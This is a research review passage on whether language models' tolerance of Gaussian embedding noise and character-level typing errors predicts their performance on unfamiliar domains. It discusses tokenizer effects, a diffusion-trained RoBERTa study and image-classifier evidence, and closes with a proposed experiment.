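Tao and colleagues attribute the larger differences under character noise to the tokenizer, which can split a misspelled word into several fragments. At a corruption rate of 10%, one wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for one missing word. Tokenizers with different vocabularies split the same misspelled word in different places, so models that use them receive different inputs.

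Much of the evidence for this explanation comes from smaller models that turn sentences into vectors. Across nine of these, the coefficient of variation under character noise was 14.2%, compared with 5.6% among those that shared one tokenizer and 8.6% among those that shared another. Tao and colleagues also trained CANINE, which reads individual characters and so has no words to break apart, in the same way as three models with ordinary tokenizers. With 10% of characters wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score on a sentence-similarity task, while the others kept 49–55%. Missing words affected all four models about equally.

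How far an edit moves a sentence's vector depends on more than the number of tokens it changes. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the token sequence by the same amount, a missing word moved the vector about three times as far as misspelled characters did. Losing a word removes some of the sentence's meaning, but a misspelling may leave enough fragments of the word to recover its meaning.

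#### Why embedding noise misses this failure

Embedding noise is added after tokenization, so the number and order of tokens stay the same, and each noisy vector is the original embedding plus noise. A typing error can replace one embedding with several unrelated ones and shift every token after it to a later position.

Gaussian noise tests don't change how text is divided into tokens, so they can't measure differences in robustness that come from the division. Two versions of the same network, trained on the same text but with different tokenizers, might have identical degradation ratios at every σ and still differ a lot on misspelled messages, because one tokenizer breaks misspelled words into more pieces than the other. The tests can't measure CANINE's advantage either, since it also comes from how the model divides text.

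A researcher who cares about typing errors should therefore add typing errors to the test text. They are easy to add, and the original answers mostly still apply. Training on noisy text can also help. When Tao and colleagues continued training a group of language models this way, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence at a character error rate of 10% fell from 0.30 to 0.17. However, the coefficient of variation across the models rose from 4.9% to about 12%, so a result for one trained model would be a poor guide to another.

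### Gaussian noise on unfamiliar datasets

Few studies have combined Gaussian noise with a real change of dataset. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Diffusion Influence Pretrained Language Models on Out-of-Distribution Data?*, did so with RoBERTa-Large, a model now several generations old. They fine-tuned it as a diffusion model, which learns to recover clean data from noisy data. Their procedure mixes each embedding x₀ with more and more Gaussian noise over 1,000 steps:

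xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, with ε ~ N(0, I)

Unlike the usual noise test, this procedure shrinks the original embedding as it adds noise. As ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, the embedding shrinks too. With the settings used, it keeps about 95% of its original size at step 100, 44% at step 400, 8% at step 700 and 4% at step 800.

The researchers trained the model on one dataset, such as short factual questions, and measured how well it restored noisy sentences from that dataset and from others, such as film reviews. The reconstruction loss combined the squared error in the embeddings with the cross-entropy of the restored words. This loss rose with the noise on every dataset but faster on the unfamiliar ones, and the gap was largest at steps 700 to 800.

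Restoring words is a different task from using them, so this may not be the link between noise and unfamiliar text that it appears to be. In one film review, the model restored "exists" as "occurs" and got every other word right. The loss went up, but the review was as favourable as before, and a classifier would probably have given the same answer. A model could also restore every word of a medical question without being able to answer it.

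The gap is largest at steps 700 to 800, which is also a reason for caution. By step 800 the noise has left almost nothing of the original sentence, so the model produces text like its training data. The model trained on questions turned film reviews into fragments full of "What" and question marks. Such output will naturally be closer to another question than to a film review. Much of the gap at these steps may therefore measure how closely a dataset resembles the training set rather than how well the model withstands noise.

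Sentence length had a large effect too. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on long film reviews, its loss was up to 155 times higher on shorter sentences than on long ones. It did poorly even on short film reviews, which they didn't count as unfamiliar.

They conclude that diffusion training makes language models less robust, partly because longer training improved reconstruction under strong noise on the familiar dataset but worsened it on an unfamiliar one. Their results don't show what Gaussian noise would do to the original RoBERTa, or to a model trained to predict the next token.

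Wang and colleagues used the reconstruction gap to detect unfamiliar text, flagging any text whose loss was above a threshold. The ROC-AUC was above 99% for most pairs of datasets. But with a model trained on short film reviews, it was only 79.5% for image captions, which are about as short and share much of the vocabulary. Such a detector needs only that unfamiliar text behave differently under noise, a much weaker condition than a noise test must meet to rank models. The approach also doesn't transfer directly to every newer diffusion model. LLaDA-8B, the model in Yadav and colleagues' comparison, masks tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise.

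### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers have compared artificial and natural shifts much more thoroughly in images than in text. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial shifts, which include Gaussian noise, predicts robustness to the natural shifts they tested only weakly, if at all. A classifier that is unusually accurate on grainy or blurred photographs may have no advantage on a new collection of ordinary ones. Of the interventions they examined, only training on more diverse data helped across several natural shifts. They consider artificial tests worthwhile for other purposes, such as security, but not sufficient as a general measure of robustness.

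This is compatible with the apparently conflicting findings of Ng and colleagues, whose results include image classifiers and artificial changes to images, because the two studies measured different things. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy and tested whether the remaining robustness carried over, while Ng and colleagues did not remove it. If better classifiers are both more stable and more accurate on new data, stability will predict that accuracy without adding any information to the clean score.

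*Substance or Style* (2023) found that the vectors large image models compute retain a lot of information about how someone had altered a picture, for example by changing its style. Yet these models do well on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet. A model's activations can evidently change while its answer stays right, so a noise test that measures only how far the activations move could give a good model a poor score.

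There is, if anything, less reason to expect tests with embedding noise to predict performance under natural shifts than to expect this of tests with pixel noise. A new collection of photographs will include some grainy ones, but unfamiliar text does not add Gaussian noise to a model's embeddings.

In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) compared models' resistance to deliberately altered text with their performance on product reviews and medical cases. They report no clear correlation for Llama2-7b, a negative one for Llama2-13b and a positive one for Mixtral-8x7b. Each correlation was calculated from a single model's scores with and without two methods for improving robustness, so it rests on very few independent observations. They also assumed that the models hadn't trained on similar reviews and medical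 cases. The study therefore can't establish whether resistance to adversarial text predicts performance on unfamiliar text, and it didn't use Gaussian noise.

### The missing experiment

A search found no study that correlates tolerance of Gaussian noise with performance on new domains or styles across language models. Such a study would take fairly little compute, because most of it could use existing open models without further training.

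A researcher could first measure each model's noise tolerance on familiar text by raising the input noise until the loss rises by 0.1 per token and recording the relative noise at that point, r*. The model still works after a rise this small. Repeating the measurement with activation noise would show whether one kind of noise predicts behaviour on unfamiliar text better than the other.

The second is performance on unfamiliar text. This is harder to test, because a model trained on much of the internet may have seen almost anything. The safest choices are models with published training data, or documents written after training ended. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform for testing language models, also includes 9,592 ready-made examples for this purpose from a public benchmark called DecodingTrust. Its score is plain accuracy, so a researcher would need a matching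 set of familiar examples for comparison. Newer models may also have trained on the public examples.

Researchers should publish the results for each domain separately because an average can hide large drops in performance. In one experiment in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023), the share of questions without an answer varied between domains from 5% to 40%. The average drop stayed low because some of the new domains were easier than the original ones, but the worst drops were much larger. A noise test might predict only the average drop or only the worst ones.

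The analysis then has to separate noise tolerance from general ability. One way is to extend the trend line for effective robustness with a second term:

logit(unfamiliar) = w × logit(familiar) + u × ln(r*) + b

The researcher fits u along with w and b. If u is indistinguishable from zero, noise tolerance doesn't help predict performance on unfamiliar text once the clean score is known. If u is clearly positive, models that tolerate more noise tend to do better on unfamiliar text than other models with the same clean score.

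Such a study needs more models than most noise experiments have used. If the correlation left after accounting for clean accuracy is 0.4, detecting it with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 48 independent models. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 86. Models from one family share much of their training data, so ten Qwen models provide less information than ten models from different developers. The researcher should also leave out each family in turn, fit the equation to the others, and test it on the family left out. Ng and colleagues did something similar when they predicted accuracy for models whose training domain they had left out of the fit.

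Studies should compare Gaussian embedding noise with other perturbations, such as dropped words, typing errors and Ng and colleagues' rewording. These alternatives need no access to the model's internals, so if they predict performance on new domains equally well, there is little reason to use embedding noise for this purpose.

A much smaller experiment could come first. Agarwal and colleagues have already trained pairs of models with nearly equal clean perplexity but very different tolerance for strong noise. If the tokenizers allow it, they could test both WikiText-103 models on SimpleBooks text and both SimpleBooks-92 models on Wikipedia text. If the more noise-tolerant model in each pair also had lower perplexity on the unfamiliar corpus, and this held over several training seeds, it would be the first direct sign that robustness to noise and robustness to unfamiliar text go together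 in language models.
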